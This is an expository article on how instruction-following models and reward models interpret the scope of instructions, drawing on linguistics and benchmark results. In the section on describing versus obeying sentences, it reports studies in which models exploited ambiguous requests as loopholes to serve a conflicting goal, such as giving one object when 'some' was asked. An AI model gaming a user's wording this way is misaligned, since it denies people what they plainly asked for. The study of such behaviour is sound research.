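# How instruction-following systems and reward models interpret the scope of an instruction

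## What the scope of an instruction is

The scope of an instruction is the part of the response, the situations, or the speakers it covers. Instructions to language models often cover only part of the response. A word limit may apply only to the abstract, or a request for plain English may apply to a letter but not to the attached contract. The model has to infer the scope from the wording and context, usually without asking.

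A user might make this request: "Write a report in three sections. In the summary, if you mention a competitor, do not name it." Here, the summary is the first of the three sections. The demand for three sections covers the whole report. The rule about competitors is narrower. It has a place (the summary), a condition (a competitor is mentioned) and a requirement (no name). A system can drop any of these parts or interpret it more broadly than the wording allows.

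| Part of the rule | If the system drops it | If the system widens it |
|---|---|---|
| Place: the summary | No competitor's name appears anywhere in the report | Names also vanish from paragraphs that sum up the later sections |
| Condition: a competitor is mentioned | The summary brings in a competitor it had no need of, unnamed | Suppliers, customers and partners go unnamed too |
| Requirement: no name | The summary names the competitor | The summary leaves competitors out altogether |

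A rule that says not to name a competitor if the summary mentions one allows exactly the same summaries as "do not name a competitor", because naming a competitor also mentions it. A system misreads the rule if it treats the if-clause as a request and looks for a competitor to mention.

These mistakes also differ in how easily a user spots them. A competitor's name in the summary is easy to see, but missing names in the third section only make the report vaguer, and the user may never connect that with the rule.

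### Local and global readings

Instructions, feedback and remembered likes are all kinds of stated preference. On a local reading, a preference covers only the clause, section or case it is attached to, while on a global reading it covers the whole response or every later case. If a user asks for a competitor not to be named "in the summary", those words strongly favour the local reading. They don't settle whether the rule still holds when the same user wants another report next week, or whether it applies to a quotation in the summary from a customer who names the competitor.

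Over-application means applying a preference outside its scope, and under-application means failing to apply it within that scope. For example, if a report should use names in its body but not in its summary, vague references in the third section are under-application and a name in the summary is over-application. *RLVF* (2024), a study of how models learn from written feedback, uses the term overgeneralization for applying feedback to prompts where it is not relevant. Its experiments used 100 pieces of feedback and compared each model's behaviour before and after learning, on prompts where the feedback applied and prompts where it did not. Both sets are necessary because a model that applied every piece of feedback everywhere would still get full marks on the relevant prompts.

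Limited scope is common in practice. *LLM Self-Correction with DeCRIM* (Ferraz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) estimated that 30% of real users' requests to language models come with constraints, meaning checkable requirements on the output, such as a word limit. *IFHierBench* (Mao and Chen, 2026) examined prompts that developers had built into applications on the code-sharing site GitHub. Of 1,232 templates with an explicit output constraint, 606 called for a structured format, and 411 of those (a third of all the templates) nested one scope inside another, such as a field inside a section. The count covers only nested formats, so it leaves out conditions like the one about competitors.

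### Embedded contexts

The if-clause in the competitor rule is an embedded context, a stretch of language whose surroundings change what it commits the speaker to. Negations, quotations and stories also create embedded contexts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) gives the example "It's the knave that stole the tarts." Anyone who sincerely asserts this must also accept that the knave did something illegal. That commitment disappears when the same words come after "if" or "the king thinks", under "not", or in a question.

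Requests work similarly. The words "mention a competitor" are an order on their own, but not in "if you mention a competitor". A system that responds to the words but ignores the grammar around them will treat the two alike.

A conditional can still convey some of what the speaker takes for granted. Someone who says "If it's the knave that stole the tarts, he will be punished" accuses nobody, but still suggests that there is a knave and that there were tarts. Likewise, a user who gives the competitor rule takes for granted that the report has a summary, whether or not any competitor comes up. A system that delivers three sections and no summary has left out something the user wanted but didn't state as an order.

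### How a policy learns to follow instructions

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text, and at that stage it does not reliably treat a question as something to answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the training that follows, gives the example of "What is the capital of France?", which a model at this stage might continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy. Developers therefore train the model on instructions paired with good answers, a step called instruction fine-tuning.

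Next, people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers use their choices to train a reward model, which gives a response a numerical score for how much people would prefer it. The language model being trained, called the policy, then writes responses to further prompts. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the policy from becoming too different from its starting version.

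InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that made this recipe standard, used about 10,000 examples for fine-tuning, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Newer recipes have many more rounds and include training in which the reward comes from checking an answer, as with a mathematics problem that has a known solution.

A policy learns how to interpret an instruction's scope from the examples and scores it gets in training. Lambert explains that the reward in this kind of training usually applies to the whole response. If the policy writes a report that never names competitors, and the report scores well because the analysis is good, the update makes the whole text more likely, including the needless vagueness in the third section.

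### The Bradley-Terry formula

A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal representation of the text into a single number. The people who supply its training data give no such numbers; they only say which of two responses they prefer. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects the two:

P(a preferred to b given x) = sigmoid(r(x,a) − r(x,b))

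Here x is the prompt, and a and b are two responses to it. The reward model gives these responses the scores r(x,a) and r(x,b), and P is the probability that a person picks a over b. The sigmoid function, sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns any difference z into a number between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives about 0.73, and a lead of three gives about 0.95. Adding ten points to every score changes none of these predictions, so a score means little unless it is compared with another score for the same prompt.

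The formula follows from a simple assumption. Give each response a positive strength, e^r(x,a) for a and e^r(x,b) for b, and let the chance that a wins be its share of the total:

P = e^r(x,a) / (e^r(x,a) + e^r(x,b))

Dividing top and bottom by e^r(x,a) produces the sigmoid.

Training lowers the loss −log sigmoid(r(x,w) − r(x,l)), where w is the response the person chose and l is the one they rejected. The loss is about 0.13 when the chosen response scores two points higher than the rejected one, and about 2.13 when it scores two points lower. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) describes this as the default objective for reward models that learn from pairs.

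*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the model's assumptions, including that preferences are transitive and that one number per response determines them, and notes that such assumptions often fail in practice. Using a single number is a problem for scope because it doesn't record which reading of a rule led to a preference. Suppose a person prefers a report that names no competitor anywhere to one that names a competitor in the summary. That choice fits both the local reading of the rule, which bans names only in the summary, and the global reading, which bans them throughout. A reward model trained on a thousand such pairs could learn to favour any report without competitors' names, and only pairs that differ outside the summary would correct it.

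### Judges and checkers

A judge is a language model that a developer prompts to assess a response, often one requirement at a time. Unlike a reward model, a judge lets the developer write the scope into the question, as in "Does the summary name a competitor?" Ferraz and colleagues asked judges about all of an instruction's constraints together and about each one separately. They concluded that GPT-4-Turbo, reasoning step by step before its verdict, was a reliable and cheaper substitute for human evaluators. The small open models of early 2024 performed much worse.

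A checker is an ordinary program with a fixed test. For the competitor rule, it could find the heading "Summary", extract the text beneath it and search that text for names on a list. It gives the same result every time, but it fails if the policy titles the section "Overview" or uses a nickname that isn't on the list.

*ScopeIF* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes each constraint by its scope, what it measures and the values it allows. It illustrates the trade-off between checking constraints with a program and with a judge model using a request for ten titles of eight words each. A program counts words perfectly but first has to find the titles, which responses set off in different ways. A judge model can find the titles but counts badly. *ScopeIF* therefore has the judge write a small program for each response. On 5,350 constraint verdicts labelled by people, the strongest of three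 judge models agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time on its own and 93.5% when it wrote programs, compared with 86.0% for fixed rules. This suggests that, on constraints like these, the rigidity of fixed rules causes more errors than the judge's poor counting.

Many benchmarks split the checking between a program and a judge. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) uses a program to check whether a section contains the word "tournament" three times, and a judge to decide whether the section explains why the event matters. The judge's F1 score against human labels was 0.73 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect), so a fair number of its verdicts were wrong.

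A scorer has to check each instruction against the part of the response it applies to. Mao and Chen describe a report whose Highlights subsection, inside an Executive Summary, must mention "YoY", short for year over year. A program that searches the whole response passes any report containing those letters, even one with no Executive Summary. If a prohibition on competitors' names doesn't cover the third section, a search of the whole report would fail a correct report that names them there. If such a program also supplied the reward, it would train the policy to read the instruction as applying to the whole report.

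### Misreading and failed execution

A system can misread the scope of an instruction, or read it correctly and fail to carry it out, and the text it produces may look the same in both cases. If a competitor's name appears in the summary despite a rule against naming competitors, the system may have taken the rule to cover only the later sections, or it may have understood the rule and slipped while handling other demands. The absence of names in the third section is also ambiguous, because the system may have had no competitor worth naming there. The cause matters because clearer wording can fix a misreading but helps much less if the system already understood the instruction.

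There is good evidence that systems fail to follow constraints they can state. In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) gave seven models 38 research briefs with fixed constraints, then pressed the models over several turns to make their proposals more novel or add a component. During this process, Kruthof also used separate queries to ask each model to restate the constraints. The restatements were about 97% accurate, but the proposals still departed from the constraints. With Claude Opus 4.6 as judge, the share of pressured runs that combined a correct restatement with a non-compliant proposal ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama-3.3-70B.

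The size of the effect is much less certain than its existence. A GPT-5.4 judge gave every model a higher rate than Opus did, and in about nine in ten of the cases Opus flagged, the model had stretched a constraint without plainly breaking it. Human raters, who saw a smaller sample, found an outright violation in 36.6% of the pressured runs, compared with 7.7% of the single-turn runs.

In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) uses programs to give each constraint both a pass or fail and a partial score. A 48-word response to a 50-word target fails but scores about 0.96. Llama 3.1 405B passed 46.4% of its checks, with an average partial score of 74.6%. Vasileva interprets such a gap as a sign that the model understood the constraint but did not follow it.

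For word counts that is persuasive, since a model that had missed the target entirely would rarely land two words away from it. It is weaker evidence about scope. A system that wrongly hides competitors' names throughout the report still gets full marks for the summary, so partial scores for the summary won't reveal the mistake. Kruthof's restatements have a similar weakness, because the queries asked for the constraints word for word. A model can copy out "in the summary" and still apply the rule to the whole report. Distinguishing the two failures requires minimal pairs, which are inputs that differ in only one respect, such as the same request with and without those three words.

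## Sentences that allow more than one scope

Some instructions allow two or three scopes, often because they contain a word such as "every" or "not", which affects how a reader interprets the words around it. *Semantic Ambiguity and Perceived Ambiguity* calls such words operators, and calls a sentence scopally ambiguous if it has several meanings because of how its operators interact.

### Quantifiers

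Suppose a company asks a language model to write to its customers about a price rise and adds "give every customer a reason". The model could choose a reason for each customer individually or put one shared reason in all the letters. "Every" and "a" are quantifiers, words that express how many things a statement is about. In the formulas below, ∀x means "for every x", ∃y means "there is a y", and gets(x,y) means that customer x's letter contains reason y.

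One reason each: ∀x (customer(x) → ∃y (reason(y) ∧ gets(x,y)))

One shared reason: ∃y (reason(y) ∧ ∀x (customer(x) → gets(x,y)))

In the first formula, the choice of reason falls inside "for every customer", so the reason may change from letter to letter. In the second, the writer must choose one reason to use for every customer. Linguists call "one reason each" the surface reading because "every" comes before "a" in the sentence, as it does in the formula. They call "one shared reason" the inverse reading. In "give a reason to every customer", "a" comes first, so the labels are reversed.

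If all the customers get the same reason, each of them gets a reason, so identical letters satisfy both formulas. Letters with no reason in common satisfy only the first. Neither formula requires the reasons to differ, so a user who wants each letter tailored to its reader wants more than either reading expresses.

A sentence's visible structure does not always determine the scope of its quantifiers. *Quantifier Scope Ambiguities* describes a theory from the 1970s, associated with Tanya Reinhart, in which a quantifier covers only what sits below it in the sentence's grammatical tree. The theory fails on "In this office somebody speaks every official language of the UNO." It allows only the reading in which one person speaks all the languages, but the sentence can also mean that, for each language, someone in the office speaks it.

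The choice of scope matters most when the output has to be exact. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) gives two readings of a requirement that every rover can guarantee never to enter a hazardous area. Either each rover avoids some hazardous area, possibly a different one for each rover, or all the rovers avoid the same one. An engineer would probably want neither, because both let a rover enter the other hazardous areas. A third formula, in which "never" takes scope over "a hazardous area", is needed to keep the rovers out of all of them.

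### Negation

"Do not use jargon because it sounds clever" has two readings. If the negation covers only "use jargon", the instruction bans all jargon and the rest of the sentence gives the reason. If it covers "use jargon because it sounds clever", the instruction bans only jargon used to sound clever. A technical term that the reader needs breaks the rule on the first reading but not on the second, so a system that removes every technical term is over-applying the rule if the user meant the second.

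"Do not use jargon because it confuses readers" has the same grammar as "Do not use jargon because it sounds clever", yet almost everyone would take the first as a complete ban. Confusing people is a good reason to avoid jargon and an unlikely reason to use it, while sounding clever is a common reason to use it. To pick the right reading, a system needs some knowledge of why people write as they do. The user can also make the scope clearer by writing "just because it sounds clever", which bans only the motive, or by putting a comma before "because", which favours the complete ban.

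### Attachment

In "list the risks and benefits in one line", the phrase "in one line" can attach to "list", which puts the whole list on one line, or only to "benefits", which lets the risks be any length. Some users would mean one line for the risks and another for the benefits. A single-line answer satisfies the first two readings but fails the third, and a two-line answer fails the first.

Mixing "and" with "or" creates a similar problem. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) uses tax rules such as one for people who live in Texas and are married or have donated to charity. The rule covers an unmarried New Yorker who has donated if "live in Texas and are married" is one condition, because donating is then enough by itself. If "are married or have donated" is one condition instead, everyone has to live in Texas, so the rule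 doesn't cover this person.

### Local contexts

How a reader interprets a clause also depends on the information already supplied by the words around it. In "add a glossary and put the glossary on the last page", the second clause presupposes a glossary. The report doesn't have one yet, but the first clause introduces one. Linguists call the information available at a given point in a sentence the local context of that point.

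Lauri Karttunen proposed in 1974 that what a clause takes for granted has to hold in its local context, not necessarily in the conversation as a whole. In "A and B", the local context of A is whatever the speakers already accept, and the local context of B is that plus A.

Irene Heim turned this idea into a calculation in 1983. Heim treats a context c as the set of situations that the speakers have not ruled out, and the meaning of a sentence as a way of updating that set:

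c + (A and B) = (c + A) + B

c + (not A) = c − (c + A)

The first rule, for "A and B", keeps the situations where A holds, then keeps those among them where B also holds. The second, for "not A", finds the situations where A holds and removes them. Even under "not", A is still evaluated against the original context c, which is why "do not move the glossary" still presupposes that there is a glossary.

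Critics objected that Heim could just as easily have written a rule for "and" that handles B before A. That rule would make the same sentences true but give the wrong results for the glossary, so Heim's rules seemed to describe the facts without explaining them. In 2009, Philippe Schlenker answered the objection by deriving local contexts from ordinary truth conditions and word order. He defined a clause's local context as the strongest information a listener could add to the clause without changing whether the whole sentence is true, however the sentence ends. After "add a glossary and", a listener can ignore every outcome without a glossary, because the request has already failed in those.

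These theories are mainly about statements, but the idea also applies to requests. In "tell every customer who complained that the complaint is closed", "the complaint" refers to whichever complaint each customer made. The conversation as a whole contains no single complaint that the phrase could refer to. A system that interpreted the phrase against the whole conversation might find the latest complaint and mention it to every customer.

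### Implicatures inside clauses

An implicature is something a listener infers from a speaker's choice of words, although the words don't state it. "Some of the codes" usually suggests "not all of them". It is harder to tell where that inference applies in "give every customer some of the discount codes". On the traditional account, which goes back to Paul Grice, the listener compares the whole sentence with a stronger one the speaker could have used, "give every customer all of the discount codes". The listener concludes that the speaker doesn't want every customer to get the full set, though some customers still could.

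Gennaro Chierchia argued in 2004 that grammar can add "but not all" inside the embedded part of the sentence, which then means that each customer gets some but not all of the codes. In later work with Danny Fox and Benjamin Spector, Chierchia attributed the effect to a silent word similar to "only". This word can attach at different points in the sentence, so on this view an implicature has its own scope.

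Bart Geurts and Nausicaa Pouscoulous posed the main experimental challenge in 2009. They showed people pictures that fitted the plain meaning of such sentences but contradicted the embedded "not all", and people overwhelmingly accepted the sentences as true. Emmanuel Chemla and Benjamin Spector replied in 2011 with graded ratings instead of true-or-false answers, and their participants gave higher ratings when the embedded reading held. This is decent evidence that the reading exists, but it doesn't show that people adopt it by default, and critics can still try to explain the ratings without a silent "only".

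Both sides agree that the inference from "some" to "not all" normally disappears under a negative word. Given the instruction "Check that no customer has used some of the codes", a customer who has used all of them should still fail the check. A system that replaced "some" with "some but not all" everywhere would wrongly pass that customer.

### How models read quantifiers

*Stochastic LLMs do not Understand Language* (2023) argued that statistical models cannot resolve quantifier scope, because doing so often takes common sense. Its evidence was a handful of prompts, including one in which a model took "Every senator in a key electoral state voted for the amendment" to be about a single state.

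*Scope Ambiguities in Large Language Models*, by Kamath, Schuster and colleagues (2024), examined the question much more thoroughly. They collected almost 1,000 ambiguous sentences with human judgements and tested models from GPT-2 to GPT-4. In one test, models had to choose between two interpretations of a sentence. Another test measured the probabilities that models assigned to text following an ambiguous sentence. Several models were sensitive to the ambiguity in ways similar to people, and the best models chose the reading that people preferred in more than 90% of cases. These results make it hard to maintain that language models are fundamentally unable to handle scope ambiguity.

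However, a model can get the usual reading right for the wrong reason. *Quantifier Scope Interpretation in Language Learners and LLMs* (Fang, Li and Cong, 2025) used 60 English sentences and their Chinese translations. It paired each sentence with two short stories, one for each reading, and measured how improbable the sentence was under each model after each story. It then compared the results with ratings from native speakers and learners of both languages. The seven models had at most 7 billion parameters, which was small even for the time, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

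For "Every child climbed a tree", most of the models favoured the surface reading, with a tree for each child, as people do. For "A child climbed every tree", people still favour the surface reading, in which one child climbs them all, but the models mostly leaned towards the inverse reading, with different children in different trees. Fang and colleagues treat this as an unexpected reversal, but in both cases the models favoured the reading in which the thing introduced by "a" can vary. They may have relied little on word order and more on a habitual reading of "every" with "a", or on what children usually do. A system with that habit would write a separate reason for each customer whether the instruction was "give every customer a reason" or "give a reason to every customer".

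Choosing the more likely reading is also easier than recognising that there are two. *Zero and Few-Shot Semantic Parsing with Ambiguous Inputs* (Stengel-Eskin, Rawlins and Van Durme, 2023) introduces AMP, a dataset that pairs ambiguous sentences with both of their logical forms. It covers quantifiers in both orders, attachment ("the man saw the boy with the telescope"), pronouns, and mixtures of "and" and "or". The prompts showed models how to translate each part of a sentence but gave no example of the ambiguity itself. GPT-3.5 almost always produced the same reading of the telescope sentences, and the same was true of "every cow saw a dog". On a measure of how often both readings appeared among a model's five most likely outputs, most models scored zero on most types of ambiguity.

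The models did better when the prompt contained conflicting examples, some translated one way and some the other. Several then reproduced the proportions in the prompt quite closely. They could represent both readings, but rarely did so unless the prompt indicated that both were possible.

In *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to write a clear version of each reading of an ambiguous sentence in plain English. Their dataset, AmbiEnt, contains 1,645 pairs of sentences, and about a third of the pairs are ambiguous. In one, "The novel has not been banned in many schools" can mean that many schools have not banned the book, or that it is false that many schools have banned it. Human reviewers judged GPT-4's answers correct 32% of the time, compared with about 90% for the versions in the dataset.

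People who labelled the ambiguous pairs in AmbiEnt barely agreed with one another (a kappa of 0.12, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Once they saw the clear versions, agreement rose to 0.67. Much of what looks like a difference of opinion between labellers may therefore come from reading the sentence differently, which matters for anyone who collects human preferences.

### What a negation covers, and what models do with it

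*ScoNe* (She et al., 2023) tests whether a model can tell which part of a sentence a negation covers. It contains 1,202 sets of six examples. In each example, the model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another that differs by one word, such as "horse" and "racehorse". Falling off a horse doesn't imply falling off a racehorse, but *not* falling off a horse does imply not falling off a racehorse. A negation that covers the fall therefore reverses the answer, while a negation elsewhere doesn't change it. Two negations that both cover the fall cancel out.

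The table compares the best results for InstructGPT, which was given worked examples and reasoned before answering, with those of a hypothetical system that ignores negation.

| Negations in the example | Extract from the first sentence | InstructGPT | Ignoring negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | "fell off a horse" | 99% | 100% |
| One, elsewhere | "did not fear anything, until he fell off a horse" | 97% | 100% |
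| Two, elsewhere | "was not proud that he fell off a horse" | 98% | 100% |
| Two, both covering the fall | "no way that the cowboy did not fall off a horse" | 89% | 100% |
| One, covering the fall | "did not fall off a horse" | 69% | 0% |
| One covering the fall, one elsewhere | "did not fall off a horse, but the competition was not too important" | 43% | 0% |

InstructGPT scored 82% overall, but a model that ignored every "not" would still score 66%. InstructGPT did worst where the scope of a single negation decided the answer. DeBERTa, a smaller model, made a different mistake after training on earlier negation data. It scored 100% when one negation covered the fall and 9% when two did, so it had learned that a negation reverses the answer but not that a second one reverses it back. After training on examples from all six groups, it scored 100% on each one.

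Newer models still have trouble with negation, though the trouble is not always about scope. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) added "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" to questions, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" On questions they had answered correctly without the negation, eight models repeated their original answer between 37% and 71% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in about 40% of cases and GPT-5.6 Luna in 52%.

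Before testing, Yoon and colleagues removed 17% of their questions for being ungrammatical, ambiguous or negated in the wrong place. "Madrid" is wrong on any literal reading of the question about Spain, so the repeated answers look like failures to carry out the negation rather than misreadings of its scope. A model might instead treat the "not" as a typing error, because people almost never ask what is *not* the capital of Spain.

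Evidence from inside the models fits failed execution better. In Gemma 3 12B, one component that helps retrieve the original answer reduced its attention to words like "Spain" from 36% to 9% when the model handled the negation correctly, but only from 38% to 17% when it failed. Artificially strengthening this and similar effects changed the answer in about 42% of the failed cases. The negation therefore did affect the model, but often too weakly to override a confident answer. This evidence comes from small open models, and larger commercial ones may fail for other reasons.

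Yoon and colleagues also trained Gemma to move further from its original answer when it had been more confident in it. The rate of changed answers rose from 58% to 97% on the type of question used in training, and from 47% to 85% on five other sets. A standard method that learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers changed every answer on the training question type, but 57% of the new answers were not the kind of thing the question asked for. The negation should have ruled out Madrid and left the request for a city intact, so this method replaced under-application of the negation with over-application.

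The wording of a negation can also change how models respond. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that accuracy on the same content differed greatly depending on whether the negation was a prefix, as in "unlikely", or the word "not". *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) found that many models changed their position on moral dilemmas when only the form of the question changed. In *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026), open-source models endorsed an act 29% of the time when prompted that someone should do it, and 80% of the time when prompted that they should *not*. Commercial models had much lower endorsement rates under negation. A developer who rewrites "avoid jargon" as "do not use jargon" therefore can't assume that a weaker model will behave the same way.

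### From describing a sentence to obeying it

Most of these tests ask a model to judge or explain a sentence, while a user wants the model to act on one. A model can be good at either task and bad at the other. InstructGPT got many of ScoNe's questions about whether one sentence follows from another wrong, yet did well when She and colleagues asked it to finish a short story. In one story, Glen is not a fan of maths and learns that a new school requires calculus. In another, Glen "isn't just a fan" but obsessive. InstructGPT gave a sensible ending for 92% of such stories without examples and 95% with them, although the test had only 74 sets of three stories. A model may therefore score poorly on describing scope because the kind of question is unfamiliar.

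Choi and colleagues found the opposite gap when they gave models a goal that conflicted with the user's. Each model had to keep as many objects as possible while complying with requests, and a user then asked for "some" of them. In a separate multiple-choice question, Llama 3.1 70B always answered that the user wanted more than one, but it handed over exactly one object in 318 of 480 trials. The size of its stock, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 objects, made little difference. Most Qwen models gave more than one.

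For the rules with "and" and "or", Choi and colleagues tested each case twice with the rewards swapped, so a model that always grouped the terms the same way would score 50 out of 100. Several models changed the grouping to suit their goal, Claude 3.7 Sonnet most of all, though none did so consistently. These models date from early 2025 or before, and the prompts gave them an explicit reason to look for a loophole, so the rates don't carry over to ordinary requests. But even when a model correctly explains what a user means, that is clearly not enough to show which reading it will act on.

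Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, found a milder gap between recognizing ambiguity and asking about it, in a setting with no conflicting goal. They tested ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 factual questions. When asked directly whether a question was ambiguous, most of the models identified 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones, partly because they also called many clear questions ambiguous. When asked to answer the questions, they typically answered more than 95% of the time, and even the most cautious model asked for clarification on only about 5% of ambiguous questions. A user who gets a confident answer can't tell that the model could have named a second reading.

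The best current models can follow an unusual reading when the prompt specifies it. Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Not What You Meant*, using sets of logical rules in which "not" has several technical meanings. A simple case would be a schedule on which Ann works if Bob does not, and Bob works if Ann does not. On one reading, Ann works because at least one consistent schedule includes her. On a stricter reading, she does not work because not every consistent schedule includes her. On a third, the answer is undetermined.

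Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered every question on the main test correctly when the prompt named the reading. Three smaller open models scored between 31% and 74%, depending on the model and the reading. When the prompt named no reading, the two leading models gave the same answers on all 120 problems, so they appear to share a default. The problems are formal puzzles with a definition of "not" in the prompt, whereas a request about jargon comes with no such definition. For the leading models, the results suggest that stating the intended reading is worth the extra words.

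## Constraints that apply to one part of a response

Many instructions state their scope explicitly, such as a request for a headline of at most 60 characters or for German in the first section only. These instructions leave little to interpret, but a system still has to find the right part of its response, meet the constraint there, and not apply it elsewhere.

### Scope, Target and Range

*ScopeIF* writes a constraint c as three parts, c = ⟨S, T, R⟩. The Scope S selects one or more segments of a response, the Target T is the thing to measure in each segment, and the Range R gives the values the measurement may take. For a response y:

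S(y) = {σ₁, …, σ_M}

y satisfies c if l_j ≤ a_j ≤ u_j for every j from 1 to M

Here M is the number of selected segments, a_j is the value measured in segment j, and l_j and u_j are the lower and upper limits for that segment. A ban sets both limits to zero, and "exactly five sentences" sets both to five. A yes-or-no requirement, such as ending with a certain phrase, counts as a measurement that must equal one. The limits can also depend on another part of the response, as when the third paragraph must have twice as many words as the second.

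The schema has four selectors:

| Selector | What it picks out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Global | The whole response | The response has exactly three paragraphs |
| Traversal | Every unit of one kind | Each paragraph has at most three sentences |
| Position | Units in a certain place | The first sentence contains the word "summary" |
| Condition | Units that pass a test | Sentences with "however" have at most 20 words |

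Selectors can nest, and then their order matters. In a response with five paragraphs of four sentences each, "the last sentence of every paragraph" selects five sentences, while "every sentence of the last paragraph" selects four, and only the response's final sentence is in both sets.

In the competitor example, the requirement for three sections has a Global scope. Its Target is the number of sections, and its Range is exactly three. The rule about competitors nests two selectors. Position selects the summary, and Condition selects the sentences in it that mention a competitor. The Target is the number of competitors' names in each of those sentences, and the Range is zero.

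A misreading changes one of these parts. Without the Position selector, the rule bans competitors' names from the whole report. If the Target is any mention of a competitor instead of a competitor's name, the summary can't refer to competitors at all. The formula also handles the if-clause correctly, because when the summary mentions no competitor, the selectors pick out nothing, M is zero and the response satisfies the rule.

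The schema can record a reading of an instruction but doesn't determine which reading is correct. For example, "List the risks and benefits in one line" has three readings, and each would need a separate formula.

### Results by type of scope

*ScopeIF* is mainly a training method, but its test set of 1,000 instructions also shows how models perform without that training. The table gives the percentage of constraints met by five of these models, all from 2025 or early 2026.

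| Model | Global | Position | Condition | Traversal | Nested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 75.1 | 70.8 | 63.5 | 59.8 | 64.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.5 | 60.8 | 61.0 | 56.6 | 56.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62.5 | 49.0 | 46.3 | 49.2 | 45.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 61.5 | 45.1 | 44.2 | 45.7 | 43.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7 | 39.5 | 39.0 | 40.8 | 32.7 |

Every model did best on constraints that cover the whole response. Only the weaker models did worst on nested scopes, although Wen and colleagues conclude that these are the hardest. Seed-2.0-Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro had their lowest scores on Traversal.

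The formula requires every selected segment to pass, which may explain why Traversal is hard even for a model that reads it correctly. If a model gets each sentence right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it gets a whole ten-sentence response right only about 60% of the time.

The type of limit also matters more than the type of scope. GPT-4.1 met 76.3% of prohibitions, 37.0% of constraints that set an exact value and 16.3% of those that set an arithmetic relation between two parts of the response, while its results by scope varied by only 17 percentage points. The comparison by scope doesn't hold the Target and Range fixed, so some of the gap between Global and the other selectors may come from a different mix of constraints.

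### Earlier benchmarks

The first widely used benchmarks barely tested scope. IFEval (2023) has 541 prompts, each with one to three constraints drawn from 25 templates. A short program checks each constraint against the whole response. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, reported that models with as few as 2 billion parameters already scored above 80% on IFEval. They argued that developers had tuned their models to those 25 templates.

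Their replacement, IFBench, has 58 new constraints on 300 prompts. One constraint requires every Nth word to be in French. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50%. Goldstein and colleagues class IFBench as global because its programs receive the whole response, while Wen and colleagues class it as scope-aware because constraints like the French one govern only some of the words. Both descriptions are accurate, since a program can receive an entire response and test only part of it.

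ComplexBench, an earlier project with the same first author as *ScopeIF*, came closer to scoped checking. In *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition*, Wen, Ke and colleagues (2024) collected 1,150 instructions whose constraints apply together, in sequence or only under certain conditions. When a program can verify a constraint, a language model first extracts the relevant passage and the program then tests it. This method agreed with human labels 95.4% of the time on such constraints, compared with 82.0% for a language model alone.

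In ComplexBench, a response that fails one requirement also fails any others that depend on it. With this rule, the benchmark matched people's choices between two responses 61.4% of the time, up from 57.4% without it. The gain is modest, but it suggests that people mark a response down more heavily when an early failure affects later steps.

### IFHierBench: a tree of constraints

IFHierBench has 600 prompts, with 150 at each of four depths of nesting. One of the examples from Mao and Chen asks for a news brief based on an article, with these constraints:

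- The whole response is a JSON object (a format for data with named fields) with the fields "headline" and "bullets".
  - The headline includes the words "report" and "policy" and has at most 60 characters.
  - The bullets field is a list of three items.
    - Each item has at most 15 words.

To make a prompt, Mao and Chen take a task from IFEval and use GPT-5.4 to remove its constraints. Their software picks a format that suits the task and builds a tree of containers inside it. A container can be a JSON object, a list, a Markdown document or a labelled section. The software then adds constraints on the text inside the containers and turns the tree into sentences.

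Two safeguards keep the software from writing prompts that can't be satisfied. A table of incompatible pairs stops it from asking for the same text in both capitals and lower case, and a calculation rules out impossible lengths. For example, "report" and "policy" take 13 characters with a space between them, so the headline can have from 13 to 60 characters.

The checker follows the same tree. It parses the response as JSON, checks the field names, extracts the headline and tests only the headline for the two words and the length. If "policy" appears in a bullet but not in the headline, the response still fails that constraint. If the checker can't find a container, the response fails that container's constraints and every constraint inside it.

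### Accuracy by depth

At depth 0, a constraint applies to the whole response, as in a request for a poem entirely in lower case. A depth-3 example asks for a riddle inside a JSON object in which one field contains another, the inner field contains a list, and the list's second item must be in lower case. Mao and Chen tested seven models. For three of them, the table gives the percentage of prompts on which the model met every constraint and the percentage of individual constraints it met.

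| Model and measure | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole prompts | 86.7 | 49.3 | 43.3 | 35.3 |
| GPT-5.5, individual constraints | 95.2 | 59.8 | 59.7 | 66.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, whole prompts | 78.7 | 42.0 | 28.0 | 22.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, individual constraints | 93.0 | 60.3 | 56.7 | 61.1 |
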